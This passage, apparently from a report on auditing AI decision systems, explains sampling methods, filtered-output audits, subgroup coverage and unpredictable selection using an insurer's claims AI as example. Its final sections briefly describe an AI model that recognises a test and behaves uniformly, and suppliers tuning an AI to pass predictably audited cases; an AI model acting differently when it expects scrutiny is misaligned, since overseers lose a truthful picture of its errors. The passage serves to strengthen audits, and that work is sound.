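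This confidence interval is valid at every step, unlike an ordinary one, which is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. The auditor can therefore stop sampling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. If the insurer paid $50 million in a month and chose a margin of 5%, it would stop when the interval was $2.5 million wide.

An AI's predictions of which transactions are wrong can shorten the audit. If the predictions are known to be accurate to within a stated percentage, the auditor can use them directly to select transactions. Otherwise, the method uses them to adjust the estimate and gives them less weight if they turn out to be unrelated to the errors. The interval keeps its guarantee in both cases.

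In simulations, selection by value needed far fewer readings than uniform selection, and good predictions reduced the number further. The main experiments used artificial transactions, sometimes only 200, so the reduction in a real company could be quite different. Like monetary unit sampling, the method misses refused claims.

### Outputs that pass through a filter

A random sample of all an AI's outputs can be misleading if people act on only some of them. Suppose the insurer immediately pays the 500 claims a month that its AI rates most likely to be valid, and staff check all the others. If half of the 500 are invalid, those errors add only 0.25 percentage points to the AI's overall error rate. A random sample of 1,000 claims from that month would include about five of the 500, too few for reviewers to notice that half of the unchecked payments are mistakes.

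In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) measured this effect in models that screen candidate designs. These models predict how well each candidate will perform, and researchers use the candidate with the highest score. They compared two models built in the same way. In random samples, the first overestimated 24.7% of candidates by more than the allowed margin, and the second 25.2%. But when each model scored 1,000 candidates, the first never overestimated its highest-scoring candidate by that much, while the second always did.

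Choosing the highest score can favour overestimates. If a model overestimates a share p of candidates, the chance that its top-scoring candidate among N is overestimated can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly Np when p is very small. To establish a failure rate below 1% in pools of 100, a random audit would have to show that p is below 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 checks with no overestimates. Ma and Zhao instead repeat the real procedure by drawing a pool, letting the model choose and checking only its choice. By the rule of three, about 300 rounds without a failure establish the same limit.

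The random audit can also be too pessimistic. Some models overestimated up to a third of random candidates but rarely chose an overestimated one from a large pool. Auditors therefore cannot correct a random audit with a standard adjustment and have to check the outputs that people use.

A result of this kind applies to one trained model and no longer holds once the model is retrained or its inputs change. In one set of tests, Ma and Zhao changed the goal of the search and repeated the audit, again using 120 evaluations. All 24 renewed guarantees held. The tests involved tuning machine-learning models and choosing neural network designs, so they do not show how large the effect would be for insurance claims. The remedy still applies, so the insurer should draw a separate sample from the 500 claims it pays without a check.

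### Small groups in a good average

A low overall error rate can also hide a group for whom the system fails. The clinical-notes model's overall agreement of 88% would have met the 83% standard, although the model was wrong about two times in five in its worst category.

Suppose 500 of the insurer's decisions each month concern patients whose records are in another language, and 20% of those decisions are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 from all the month's decisions would contain about five from this group, with a one-in-three chance that all five are correct. If one of the five is wrong, the exact 95% interval for the group's error rate runs from 0.5% to 72%. But if the insurer drew 14 decisions at random from the group itself, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Setting a minimum number of readings for each group that matters therefore adds little work.

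The number of groups grows quickly when auditors combine characteristics. Ten diagnoses, five languages and four regions make 200 groups, so 1,000 readings would allow only five per group. The insurer could cover different groups in different months, or use an adaptive audit to look for the worst ones. If it tested 20 groups separately at the 5% level, it would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if all 20 met the standard.

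### Predictable selection

People who know which cases auditors will read can prepare those cases and neglect the rest. If the insurer always reviews claims above $20,000, its staff may take extra care with those claims, and a supplier may tune its AI to do well on them. The reviewed claims would then improve, while a $19,000 claim would be handled as badly as before.

Shekhar and colleagues imagine someone who knows every misstatement and wants to convince an observer of the total by revealing as few transactions as possible. If that person chooses the transactions by a fixed rule, the observer has reason to doubt the total until the unrevealed transactions are too small to matter. Choosing at random can convince the observer with far fewer transactions.

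Kaur points out that an AI model which recognises a test might follow a single strategy throughout it. All the answers would then share one cause, so asking more questions would add little information. Retrospective audits have an advantage here because auditors choose which outputs to examine after the system has issued them. They lose this advantage if the system or its operators can predict which outputs the auditors will choose.

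The insurer can publish its selection rule and still keep the choice unpredictable. It could freeze the month's log, then take the seed for its random draw from a later public lottery. Anyone could repeat the draw afterwards, though the result would have been unknown while the decisions were being made. A 1% chance of selection does little to deter someone from hiding one bad decision, but if they hide 300, there is a 95% chance that the auditors will draw at least one.
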